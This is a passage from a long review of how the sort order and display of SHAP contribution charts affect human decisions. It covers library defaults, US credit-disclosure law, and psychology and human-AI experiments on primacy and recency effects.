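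For the credit applicant, the red block covers 12 to 54, with high debt from 12 to 28 and late payments from 28 to 54. The blue block for long employment covers 54 to 72. The lower end of the plot is the baseline plus only the negative contribution (30 − 18 = 12), and the upper end is the baseline plus only the positive ones (30 + 26 + 16 = 72). The baseline of 30 falls inside the late-payments segment, so readers can't start there and follow the plot one factor at a time, as they could in a waterfall plot.

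The force plot puts positive contributions (the red block) on the left, while bar charts put them on the right. According to a reply in *alternative shap.visualize*, a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, reversing the force plot's sides would push the bars off the plot for large predictions if the baseline had to stay in view. In the credit example, a red block to the right of 54 would extend to 96.

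### Software defaults

Many designers will probably keep the software's default settings. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list version 0.52.0, from 28 May 2026, as the latest release. According to its documentation, SHAP's bar chart orders factors by magnitude by default and shows at most ten bars. SHAP's waterfall chart also orders factors by magnitude and shows at most ten rows, including one for the remaining factors. The census example has 12 factors, so the waterfall names nine and combines the other three in the bottom row.

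SHAP's force plot labels a factor only if the size of its contribution, ignoring its sign, is more than 5% of the total size of all contributions, so the number of labeled factors varies. In the credit example, that total is 26 + 16 + 18 = 60, so a factor needs a contribution of more than 3 points to be labeled. Smaller factors still appear, but as unlabeled segments. In March 2024, SHAP's developers corrected how this threshold applied to negative contributions, so older versions may label the same case differently.

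Other libraries choose and order factors differently, even when their charts look almost the same. shapiq's bar chart for a single prediction uses code adapted from SHAP, but it sorts factors by signed contribution, from highest to lowest. If there are more than ten factors, the most negative ones are the first to lose their own rows. This may be a side effect of using the same code for global explanations, where the library removes the signs first, so sorting from highest to lowest also sorts by magnitude.

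| Chart | Default order | Factors shown | Remaining factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP bar chart | Magnitude | Up to 10 bars | Combined in the last bar |
| SHAP waterfall | Magnitude | Up to 10 rows | Combined in the bottom row |
| SHAP force plot | By sign, largest next to the prediction | All, as segments | Small ones have no name |
| shapiq bar chart, one prediction | Descending | 10 | Combined in an extra row |

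Pyreal, a library from the developers of Sibyl, plots five factors by default and lets the designer select the largest, the most positive or the most negative. The waterfall plot in shapviz keeps the largest contributions regardless of sign, and the designer can re-sort them without changing which factors appear. Its force plot has a default limit of six factors, so switching from the waterfall to the force plot can shorten the list.

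### What United States credit law requires

Lenders in the United States often have to give reasons when they reject an applicant. The two main statutes are the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*. They add that SHAP values can help a lender review its reasons but do not make those reasons legally sufficient.

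The Fair Credit Reporting Act does specify an order for the factors behind a credit score. It defines "key factors" as the elements or reasons that adversely affected a person's score, listed in order of how much they affected it. A lender that rejects someone on the basis of a credit score has to disclose the score and these factors. The disclosure is limited to four factors, except that the number of recent credit enquiries must appear even if it would be a fifth.

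For the credit applicant, the list would be late payments followed by high debt. It ranks factors by their contribution to the risk score, from highest to lowest, and stops before the first negative contribution. It therefore omits long employment, even though long employment lowered the score more than high debt raised it.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers the lender's decision, not just the credit score. A rejected applicant is entitled to a statement of the specific principal reasons. The regulation doesn't set an order or a maximum number of reasons, but according to its official commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without giving an amount or direction.

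The commentary allows several ways of selecting the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another uses the average for all applicants. These are different baselines, and in the previous section's example, changing the comparison group moved debt above late payments. The leading reason for the same rejection could therefore depend on which accepted method the lender uses.

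The Fair Credit Reporting Act likewise requires an order of importance but doesn't prescribe a formula for it. Geng and colleagues calculate the contributions in a logistic regression by multiplying each coefficient by the factor's value, without subtracting an average, but use SHAP for a model made of decision trees. The choice of method can change the order, as it did for late payments and debt in the previous section.

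Neither set of rules requires the lender to mention favourable factors. Both apply to what the applicant receives after a decision, so they do not govern the order of factors on the screen that a loan officer uses to make the decision.

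## The view that order changes decisions

Some people, including Zytek and colleagues in 2021, have expected the order of factors on a screen to affect decisions. They can cite decades of psychology experiments in which changing the order of the same information changed people's judgements. Most of these experiments concerned people, products or court cases, so their relevance depends on whether reading a list of contributions is a similar task.

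### Experiments on people and products

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the classic experiment in 1946. According to the Bonn Institute, a German journalism organisation, he gave people six adjectives describing a person and asked for their impression. One group got "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and the other got the same words in reverse. The group that started with "intelligent" described the person much more positively. The first group's list resembled a contribution list in descending order and the second group's resembled one in ascending order, and the result was primacy. Norman Anderson reported primacy in impressions of personality again in 1965, using a more general design.

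In an experiment with far more information, participants read 48 sentences covering 12 attributes of each of four cars, then immediately chose the car they would prefer to buy. Two of the cars had the same seven good points and five bad ones. One car's good points all came before its bad points, and the other's all came after, with the sentences about all four cars mixed together. Participants clearly preferred the car whose good points came first, and they never noticed that the two cars were identical.

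The other two cars had only four good points each, so the identical pair had little competition. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the pair three good points each and the other cars six, and order still had a strong effect. The pair was not necessarily worse overall, because its three good points, including mileage, were the ones participants rated most influential. A contribution list in ascending or descending order has a similar structure, since all the factors of one sign come before all those of the other.

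Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006), in *Leader-Driven Primacy*, studied choices between two brands. They first showed participants information that favoured one brand, making it the early leader, and then showed the remaining attributes. The products were backpacks, winter coats and restaurants, according to a news agency report, *Study: Information order shapes bias* (2006). The two brands were equally attractive in the first study, but one was inferior in the second, in which some participants never had to say which brand they thought was ahead. The early information biased the choice in both studies. Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006), in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, also found that order could lead people to choose an inferior option.

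In a third study, Carlson and colleagues looked for a way to reduce the effect. According to *Study: Consumers distort information to support their preferences* (2006), a Penn State University release, participants who concentrated on each brand as a whole were less influenced by the early information than those who concentrated on individual features. A contribution list divides a case into individual features, so it may encourage readers to think in the way that is more influenced by early information. But Sibyl's screeners also had a written account of the referral, which could help them think about the case as a whole.

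These consumers compared two brands, whereas a screener considers one child at a time. The experiments by Bond and colleagues are closer to the screener's task because they involved a single option. In three experiments, people's first impression of the option biased their ratings of later attributes, even though they had not yet committed to a decision.

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) applies this research to machine-learning models that consist of a list of rules. Extrapolating from other tasks, it predicts that analysts will favour the rules at the top, and that this will do most harm when the order is unrelated to the rules' strength, for example when they appear in the order an algorithm found them. The review also describes an experiment in which people used documents to reach a judgement. An order effect appeared with the ordinary interface but disappeared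 when the software rearranged the documents to counteract primacy.

### Why position might matter

The simplest explanation for primacy is that people pay less attention as a list goes on. Suppose each sentence about a car gets 95% of the weight of the previous sentence about that car. With equal weights, seven good points and five bad ones would give a total of +2. With the falling weights, the total would be about +2.9 for a car with its good points first and about +0.1 for a car with its bad points first. So a small decline from one item to the next can have a large effect over a long list.

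A reader who stops early gives no attention to the remaining factors. *Sequential sampling model for multiattribute choice alternatives with random attention time* describes a mathematical model in which a person considers one attribute for a random length of time before moving to the next. Changing the order of the attributes changes the probability of each choice. If the first attribute is enough for the person to decide, the later ones cannot affect the decision. This result is theoretical, but it could apply to people who work quickly, such as Sibyl's screeners.

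An early favourite can produce primacy even in someone who reads every item carefully. Carlson and colleagues argue that once a brand takes the lead, consumers interpret new information in its favour. Asch's list shows how this might happen, because "critical" could suggest good judgement in a person who is intelligent and industrious but hostility in one who is envious and stubborn. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a similar effect among students playing jurors, whose tentative verdicts affected their final ones.

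Anchoring means starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a study in which people estimated quantities and saw an anchor either before or after the relevant information. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the anchor, as a share of the distance between the anchor and the true value, so a lower figure means stronger anchoring. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. This supports primacy, but the study needs confirmation because the reported effect size of 0.52 doesn't match the published averages and standard deviations, which imply about 0.8.

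In a contribution list, the top bar could act as an anchor or a standard of comparison. *Cost Conscious?* cites research in which early options set the reference point for judging later ones. A bar of +16 might look modest after one of +26 but large after one of +2. Sibyl also displays the risk score, which could be a stronger anchor than any single bar. The score stays the same however the reader sorts the table, so anchoring on it would tend to reduce the effect of order.

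People remember the first and last items in a list better than those in the middle, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains. Better memory for the last items can produce recency if someone has to decide after the information has gone. In an experiment on choosing works of art, a distracting task after the final option weakened recency, as one would expect if memory were the cause.

Researchers disagree about whether to expect primacy or recency. *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians* argues that primacy is more likely in decision-making because more evidence and better-developed explanations support it. However, the best-known formal model predicts recency for many tasks that involve conflicting evidence.

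### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model in 1992 to predict when each order effect would occur. In the model, a person starts with a belief between 0 and 1, called the anchor, and adjusts it in response to new evidence. The adjusted belief becomes the anchor for the next adjustment.

Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT* that the stronger the current belief, the more negative information lowers it and the less positive information raises it. They call this a contrast or surprise effect. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues used the same assumption in their experiments in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*.

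When people judge whether each item counts for or against a claim, the model uses one formula for each direction:

- Evidence against the claim: new belief = old belief + α × old belief × s
- Evidence for the claim: new belief = old belief + β × (1 − old belief) × s

Here s is the strength of the evidence, from −1 to +1. The sensitivities α and β measure how strongly the person responds to negative and positive evidence, respectively, from 0 (no response) to 1 (full response).

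To apply the model to the credit applicant from the earlier sections, suppose that a loan officer starts with a belief of 0.30 that the applicant is a bad risk and has sensitivities of 1. The officer treats the contributions as evidence, with strengths of +0.26 for late payments, +0.16 for high debt and −0.18 for long employment. In descending order, the first step is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.26 = 0.48. The other steps work in the same way:

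| Order of the factors | Start | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descending: +0.26, +0.16, −0.18 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Ascending: −0.18, +0.16, +0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Magnitude: +0.26, −0.18, +0.16 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

These strengths are assumed for illustration. A SHAP contribution is a share of a model's score, and nobody has shown that a contribution of +26 changes a loan officer's belief the way evidence with a strength of 0.26 would.

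Long employment reduces the belief by 0.10 when it comes last but by only 0.05 when it comes first, because the belief is lower at that point. Because of this recency effect, the belief ends higher with the ascending list, which puts the two factors that count against the applicant last. If the officer rejects anyone whose risk seems greater than 0.50, they will accept the applicant after reading the descending list but reject the same applicant after reading the ascending one.

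If both sensitivities are 1, reversing the order of a positive item of strength p and a negative item of strength −n changes the final belief by p × n, whatever the starting belief. Several positive items can be combined into one. Late payments and debt together have a strength of 1 − (0.74 × 0.84) = 0.38. Multiplying this by 0.18 gives about 0.07, the difference between 0.46 and 0.53.

The gap is therefore largest when the evidence on both sides is strong. If all the evidence points the same way, the gap is zero. In the example, late payments and debt alone would raise the belief to 0.56 in either order. A list of the "key factors" behind a credit score contains only adverse factors, so with constant sensitivities the model predicts that the order of the list would not affect how risky the applicant seems.

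Researchers have tested the model widely in accounting, where auditors revise their opinions as they collect evidence. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) is an early example, and *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews the studies that followed. The experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* support the prediction about conflicting evidence, since recency was greater when the items of evidence were further apart in value. Recency also persisted after participants were trained, which suggests that a warning on the screen might not be enough to prevent it.

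### One judgement or several

The calculation above assumes that the officer pays full attention to every row. If both sensitivities instead fall from 1 for the first row to 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the third, the descending list ends at 0.50 and the ascending list at 0.35. The same model then predicts primacy, because the officer responds only weakly to the last row.

The prediction also depends on when people make their judgement. Hogarth and Einhorn distinguish step-by-step judgement, where people update their belief after each item, from end-of-sequence judgement, where people give one judgement after all the items. For short, simple tasks, they expected recency with step-by-step judgement and primacy with end-of-sequence judgement. For complex tasks, they expected recency with both, because combining many items at the end takes so much effort that people update their belief as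 they go along.

A loan officer who sees the whole list could combine the evidence before making a single adjustment. The three strengths sum to 0.26 + 0.16 − 0.18 = +0.24, and the belief becomes 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.24 = 0.47, whatever the order of the rows. Order would matter only if it affected how the officer combined the rows, for example by leading the officer to give the top row extra weight.

In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) compared the two methods directly. They gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case, with four pieces of evidence from the prosecution and four from the defence. Some participants saw the prosecution's evidence first, and others saw the defence's first. One group estimated the probability of guilt after every piece of evidence, and the other only after each set of four.

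| How participants judged the evidence | Final estimate of guilt, prosecution last | Final estimate of guilt, defence last | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every piece | 67% | 48% | Recency |
| After each set of four | No significant difference between the orders | | None found |

The verdicts followed the same pattern. In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece but saw the second set all at once. Their final estimates were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that was not statistically significant. These comparisons had only about 40 to 50 participants per order, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

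The design is similar to sorting risk and protective factors by sign, and putting the defence first corresponds to listing risk contributions in ascending order. When participants judged every piece of evidence, this order produced the higher estimate of guilt, as the belief-adjustment model predicts. When participants considered the same evidence in sets, order had no detectable effect. Some earlier experiments on legal judgements found primacy and others found recency. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that differences in when people gave their judgements may explain some of this variation.

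Asking people for a judgement may change their next one. In *The cost of asking*, White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020) showed people two items with opposite qualities, such as a trustworthy and an untrustworthy celebrity. People rated the second item more extremely when they had also rated the first than when they had only looked at it. White and colleagues found a similar effect in four experiments on workplace surveys, with 868 people in total. This suggests why recency may be stronger when people judge each item as they go, although it is not an order effect, because the items came in the same order in both conditions.

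Seeing all the information at once can also reduce the influence of the latest item. In a forecasting experiment, people who saw values appear one by one anchored on more recent values than people who saw the complete series. A table of contributions is more like the complete series, although someone reading from top to bottom still sees the rows in sequence.

Sarnoff found substantial order effects in probability estimates, but only among a quarter to a third of participants. These participants overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with what they already believed. An average effect among screeners could likewise come from a minority of them, while most made the same decision with either list.

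### Applying the results to contribution lists

A contribution list differs from most of these materials because it shows how much each factor counted. Asch's participants had to judge how bad it was to be stubborn, and they could interpret "critical" in more than one way. A loan officer who sees −18 beside long employment knows the direction and size of its effect on the score. The software has also added up the contributions, so an officer who accepts the final score of 54 doesn't need to weigh the evidence again.

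This answer is convincing if the reader only wants to understand the score, but less so if the reader has to make a decision, because the decision also depends on other considerations. Sibyl's screeners, for example, did not always accept the score. A screener who thinks the model has given a factor too much or too little weight has to form a separate judgement, much as the car buyers did, and an early impression could affect that judgement.

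The rows of a contribution list also stay on the screen. The car buyers had to choose after reading 48 sentences, so part of the effect may have come from what they could remember. Readers of a list can check any factor again, so better memory for the last items should matter less. Falling attention and early favourites could still matter, since people may not look back even when they can. Length also matters, because a ten-row table fits on one screen, while scrolling through Sibyl's first version would have been much more like reading a sequence.

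The same table could have an order effect in one team of screeners and none in another, depending on how they use it. Someone who looks over ten rows and then makes one decision is like the participants in Qiao and Lagnado's study who saw the evidence in sets, among whom the study found no order effect. A team that discusses the table row by row, giving an opinion on each factor, is closer to the group that showed strong recency.

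The psychological evidence makes it plausible that order affects decisions, but it doesn't establish in which direction. Falling attention and early favourites give the first factors more weight (primacy), while revising an opinion after every row gives the last factors more weight (recency). The two effects could partly cancel out in the same reader.

Even a consistent effect on people's beliefs would change only some of their decisions. In the credit example, the difference of 0.07 between ascending and descending order changes the decision because the officer's limit of 0.50 lies between the two results. If the limit were 0.40 or 0.60, the decision would be the same in either order. An order effect of this size would mostly change decisions in borderline cases, and among those, mainly the ones with substantial evidence on both sides.

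## The view that order effects are small when people work with AI explanations

In most of the experiments in the previous section, people judged personalities, products or evidence without help from AI. Several researchers who varied order in tasks with an AI system found small effects or none. Pesenti and colleagues argue most firmly that the effects are small, in reply to a 2021 experiment that found clear ones.

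### Early successes and early errors

In the 2021 experiment reported in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues gave 110 university students an AI tool for searching cooking videos. The students had to decide whether the kitchen staff in 30 videos had followed nine rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. They searched for an action, an object and a location, and the tool sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. It recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Four rules depended on its strengths and four on its weaknesses, and the ninth checked whether the students were paying attention.

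About half the students started with the rules that suited the tool, and the rest with the rules that exposed its weaknesses. Within each half, some also saw explanations of the results, which showed the relevant video segments, the activities the tool had detected in them, and its confidence. This made four groups of 26 to 29 students.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first gave more wrong answers about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first. Order accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in errors (a partial eta squared of 0.058), or a difference of about half a standard deviation between the groups. However, students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated the tool's accuracy on the things it recognised well. Nourani and colleagues conclude that the tool's early successes led students to rely on it too much, while its early errors led them to rely on themselves.

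Explanations had no significant effect on the number of errors, and the researchers found no evidence that explanations weakened the effect of order. Explanations made students more confident about predicting the tool's output, but those predictions were right only about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing.

The over-reliance is an inference, because the researchers counted wrong answers about the rules and didn't measure how often students accepted a wrong search result. Tiredness could also have contributed, since students who started with the tool's strengths didn't reach the rules it handled badly until the end, when they may have been less willing to check the videos themselves.

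### Trust when accuracy rises or falls

A year earlier, three of the same researchers had found no significant effect of order on trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs, with boxes that the researchers had placed themselves but presented as an AI system's detections of human faces. Everyone saw 18 errors in total, but accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

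Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with three statements about the system, such as "The system performs reliably." These trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three orders. But participants had noticed the changes in accuracy. Those who saw it rise rated the system's development almost two standard deviations more favourably than those who saw it fall. Having to correct the boxes, rather than only say whether they were right, did reduce trust.

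The study had about 50 people for each order, so it was likely to detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more. The effect on errors in the 2021 experiment was about that size, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The studies also measured different outcomes, and people's ratings of a system may not match how they use it.

People's opinions of a system can also change while its accuracy stays constant. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), the same three researchers kept accuracy at 80% throughout. Participants' estimates of accuracy fell between the first and third rounds in the face-detection task, but rose in a task where people checked how a system had classified textbook passages. A study of order therefore needs a comparison group with evenly spread errors, which the 2021 experiment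 lacked.

The first textbook experiment also showed the five words that contributed most to each classification, which is fairly close to a contribution table. Some participants could move the words they considered most important to the top. However, Honeycutt and colleagues were comparing types of feedback, so they did not test whether the order of the words affected participants' judgements.

### Boxes to confirm or correct

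In a paper published in the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence proceedings in March 2026, Pesenti and colleagues thought that the earlier studies had left the question open. The students in the 2021 experiment chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the tool. The 2020 study measured what people said about the system but not how far they followed it. Pesenti and colleagues wanted a task closer to explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct a model's explanations and an algorithm uses the corrections to improve the model.

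Their participants saw blurred photographs that each contained one face. A box marked the part of the image that had supposedly led a classifier to detect a face, although the classifier was fictitious. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. A correct box matched the face exactly, while a misplaced one covered a quarter of the correct area or none of it. Half the photographs were easy and half difficult, according to pilot studies.

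The researchers measured the quality of feedback by how much of the correct area the participant's final box covered. They measured agreement with the model by how much the participant's box overlapped with the model's box. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Participants also rated the model's accuracy and their trust in the model on a scale from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 photographs in a single session, and the model was right 60% of the time overall. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed constant. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs. The model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first session. Participants then heard that the model had been updated, and everyone saw the same second session, in which it was right 60% of the time. In the table, "rose" and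 "fell" describe the change from the first half or session to the second.

| Measure | Accuracy rose | Accuracy constant | Accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single session: quality of feedback | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Single session: agreement with misplaced boxes in difficult photographs | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Single session: trust and perceived accuracy | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| Second of two sessions: quality of feedback | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
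| Second of two sessions: overall agreement | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Second of two sessions: trust and perceived accuracy | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Pesenti and colleagues consider only the result in the second row a clear order effect. People who saw most of the errors early agreed less with misplaced boxes in difficult photographs. Like the 2021 result, this is a primacy effect in which early errors made people less willing to follow the system. Their ratings did not show the effect, so they may not have noticed that they were behaving differently.

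Order also had small effects on the quality of feedback for misplaced boxes. In the single session, the score was 0.70 when accuracy fell and 0.67 when it was constant. In the second of the two sessions, it was 0.68 after a poor first session and 0.70 after a good one. Pesenti and colleagues caution that these differences may be noise.

They do not report standardised effect sizes, and whether the one clear effect is small depends on the comparison. The difference of 0.05 is only a twentieth of the scale, but it is about half the standard deviation of people's scores on these photographs (about 0.1), which is similar to the 2021 effect on errors. Because it involved only eight of the 40 photographs, it would change a person's average agreement over the whole session by only about 0.01.

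Those eight photographs may be the most relevant to someone like a child-welfare screener. Participants could ignore a misplaced box when the face was easy to see, but they had more reason to rely on the model when the face was hard to find. Screeners usually have a similar reason to rely on the model, because nothing on the screen shows whether a child will come to harm.

The second experiment gives stronger evidence against a large effect. Average agreement differed by 0.02 between people whose first session was poor and those whose first session was good. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0 to 0.05, so a much larger effect on overall agreement is unlikely in this task. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

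They conclude that order effects "do not appear to pose a significant issue" for explanatory interactive learning. They planned the sample to give an 82% chance of detecting small-to-medium effects, so they could have missed smaller ones. They limit their conclusion to the timing of a model's errors and recommend studying other kinds of order, such as the sequence of easier and harder explanations.

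### Two explanations of the same claim

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, came closer to testing the order of factors, because they rearranged information about a single case. They used a language model to write two explanations of whether a claim was true. The content explanation discussed the claim's wording and structure, and the social explanation discussed the speaker and the setting.

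In their first study, 45 people each judged eight claims about COVID-19, then judged them again after reading two explanations for each claim, one suggesting that it was true and the other that it was false. The explanations appeared together, one above the other, without an overall verdict from the AI.

Gong and colleagues found that people did not revise significantly more decisions when the content explanation was above the social one than when the order was reversed. Putting the accurate explanation above the inaccurate one made no significant difference either. Order also made no significant difference in a separate group of 41 people who saw explanations that agreed with each other.

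The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Forty-five people each judged eight claims, for a total of 360 decisions, or about 180 for each order. If people revised 20% of their decisions with one order, they would have had to revise about 33% with the other for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate is rough because it treats all the decisions as independent. Still, the study would probably have missed an effect that changed one decision in 20.

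Gong and colleagues suspected that the display itself had weakened any order effect, because both explanations were visible at once and people had already committed themselves to an answer. In a second study with 231 people, they therefore removed the initial judgement and showed the explanations one after the other. Participants judged the claim after the first explanation and again after the second. This time, order did make a difference for claims about COVID-19, as shown by a score from 0 to 100 that combined accuracy with confidence:

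| First explanation | Score when the second explanation agreed | Score when the second explanation disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 37 | 29 |
| Social | 69 | 18 |

When the social explanation came first, the score depended much more on whether the second explanation agreed with it. The reported effect is fairly large (partial eta squared 0.122), but the published averages and standard deviations imply an even larger one, so its size needs confirmation. The researchers found no such effect for political claims. When they counted only whether the answers were correct, they found none for either topic, so order seems to have influenced people's confidence more than their answers.

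The paper therefore only partly supports the view that order hardly matters. Its results fit those of Qiao and Lagnado, who found an order effect when people judged each piece of evidence separately but not when they judged the evidence in sets. But Gong and colleagues also changed the recruitment platform and the main outcome between their two studies, so they cannot attribute the different results to the display alone.

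Sibyl's table is more like the display in the first study, and a screener who has read the referral may already have an opinion. This is probably the best reason in these studies to expect little effect from sorting the table differently.

### From cases and explanations to factors

The experiments with videos and photographs varied the order of cases, not the order of factors within one explanation. After a year with a model, a screener may no longer be influenced by whether its first few predictions were right, but every new contribution table still has a top row that could influence the decision. The results of Pesenti and colleagues therefore don't show that the order of factors is harmless, and the 2021 experiment is not evidence that ascending and descending lists lead to different decisions.

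The tasks also required different kinds of judgement. Someone checking a box around a face compares it with the photograph and has no positive and negative factors to weigh. Someone reading disagreeing explanations of a claim does have to weigh them against each other, but there were only two, whereas a contribution table often has ten or more rows.

Gong and colleagues also excluded people who could not say whether the two explanations agreed. This was a sensible check on data quality, but it would have removed many people who had read only the top explanation. These readers are the most likely to be affected by the order of a contribution list, particularly if they have to decide quickly.

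Even an effect too small for these experiments to detect could matter when a tool is widely used. If every agency in the United States used such a table and its sort order changed one screening decision in 100, about 43,000 of the 4.3 million referrals in 2018 would have been screened differently. A shared default could also push most of those decisions in the same direction, so the changes would not cancel out as random mistakes might.

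## The view that other display choices matter more

The designer of a contribution list must choose a chart type, labels for the two directions of contribution, and whether to print the numbers. People who think these choices matter more than the order of the factors can point to experiments in which participants found the same model clearer or more trustworthy in one display than in another.

### Chart types

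Collaris and colleagues expected people to learn more from SHAP's waterfall and force plots than from bar charts, because those plots also show how the contributions add up. In their first experiment, 267 people with at least a bachelor's degree used one of the three charts to answer nine questions about the predicted price of a house in Boston. They then used a different chart to answer the same kinds of questions about a second house. The model used 12 factors, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms.

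Two questions asked which factors had the largest contributions, four mainly concerned direction, and three required participants to combine several contributions. The published regression coefficients imply roughly these rates of correct answers for a typical participant:

| Chart | Largest contributions | Direction | Combined contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
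| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

On average, the waterfall plot was not significantly better than the bar chart, even when people had to combine contributions. It had a slight advantage only among people who had already used another chart. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the effort of reading a more complex chart may cancel out the benefit of the extra information. A large difference between the two charts is unlikely, though the experiment can't rule out a small one. For the questions about the largest contributions, a rough 95% confidence interval for the waterfall plot is 83% to 92%, compared with 87% for the bar chart.

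The force plot did worse on two of the three types of question. People also took longer to find the largest contributions with it and rated it less informative. Collaris and colleagues report that the force plot's disadvantage disappeared when people saw it second, perhaps because they had learned from the first chart what to look for. Judging by their coefficients, the disadvantage seems to have disappeared for combining contributions but not for finding the largest ones. They advise against force plots and tentatively recommend bar charts.

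A follow-up experiment with 279 other people used the downward-running waterfall plot described earlier and a force plot with the positive contributions on the right. Neither change led to a notable improvement. People did slightly worse than in the first experiment at finding the largest contributions, including those who used the bar chart, which had not been redesigned. The decline was therefore probably due to differences between the participants in the two experiments. The force plot's disadvantage seemed smaller this time, but the evidence for that was weak.

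In the follow-up, Collaris and colleagues were interested in the direction of reading. Turning a waterfall plot upside down can move the largest contribution from the top row to the bottom, but they did not compare ascending, descending and magnitude order.

The type of chart had little to do with the most common mistake. When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a factor increased, 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. The correct answer was that they couldn't tell, because a SHAP contribution does not show how the prediction would respond to a further change. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, for example that more crime makes houses cheaper. A rejected loan applicant who wanted to know what to change could make the same mistake regardless of how the factors were sorted.

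### Explicit amounts

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared six displays of the same loan model. The model used five factors, including sex, and was biased against women. In a test, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each of the 438 participants saw one type of display for a series of applicants. They answered questions about whether the model would approve the loan, which factor mattered most, and which factors pushed the model towards approval or rejection. They also rated how biased the model seemed and how much they trusted it.

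Four of the displays showed contributions: SHAP's waterfall and force plots, LIME's bar chart, and a coloured table from a software package called ELI5. A fifth, the ceteris-paribus plot, has a separate graph for each factor and shows how the prediction would change if only that factor changed. The sixth, called Anchors, gives if-then rules under which the model keeps making the same prediction. Higher scores in the table mean better comprehension, more perceived bias or more trust:

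| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus plots | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Comprehension differed most between the four displays that state the size and direction of each contribution and those that leave people to infer them. This is partly because the questions asked for exactly the information that only those four displays state. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that ceteris-paribus plots were not designed to show how important each factor is. Scores differed much less among the four displays of contributions.

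Another experiment tested explicitness more directly. One group used ordinary ceteris-paribus plots, and another used the same plots with added values that appeared when they pointed at a graph, showing the model's output and the size and direction of each factor's effect. The added values raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26. If comprehension scores were normally distributed, the average person with the added values would have scored higher than about three-quarters of the people without them.

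The effects on perceived bias and trust are less certain. Kaufman and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for all three results, but with about 75 people in each group, differences of 0.22 and 0.26 would normally give p-values above 0.1. This may be because they counted each applicant's case as a separate observation, although answers from the same person are not independent. The effect on comprehension is large enough to be convincing either way.

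The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of adding numbers to a bar chart, because the original plots did not state contributions at all, whereas the bars in a contribution table already show size and direction. Printing "+26" beside a bar would probably help readers compare close values such as +16 and −18, but the gain in comprehension is likely to be smaller than 0.68.

### Words and colours for the two directions

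Sibyl's screeners had trouble with the word "positive" when it meant a higher risk. Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022) tested two remedies for this kind of problem in *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, using loan applications and music recommendations. The first, positive framing, expresses every contribution in terms of the outcome the user regards as good. A loan applicant would see how much each factor raised or lowered her eligibility instead of her risk. The second adds a label that states the direction in words, such as "this feature leads to +5% eligibility", so that readers don't have to work out what a plus sign means.

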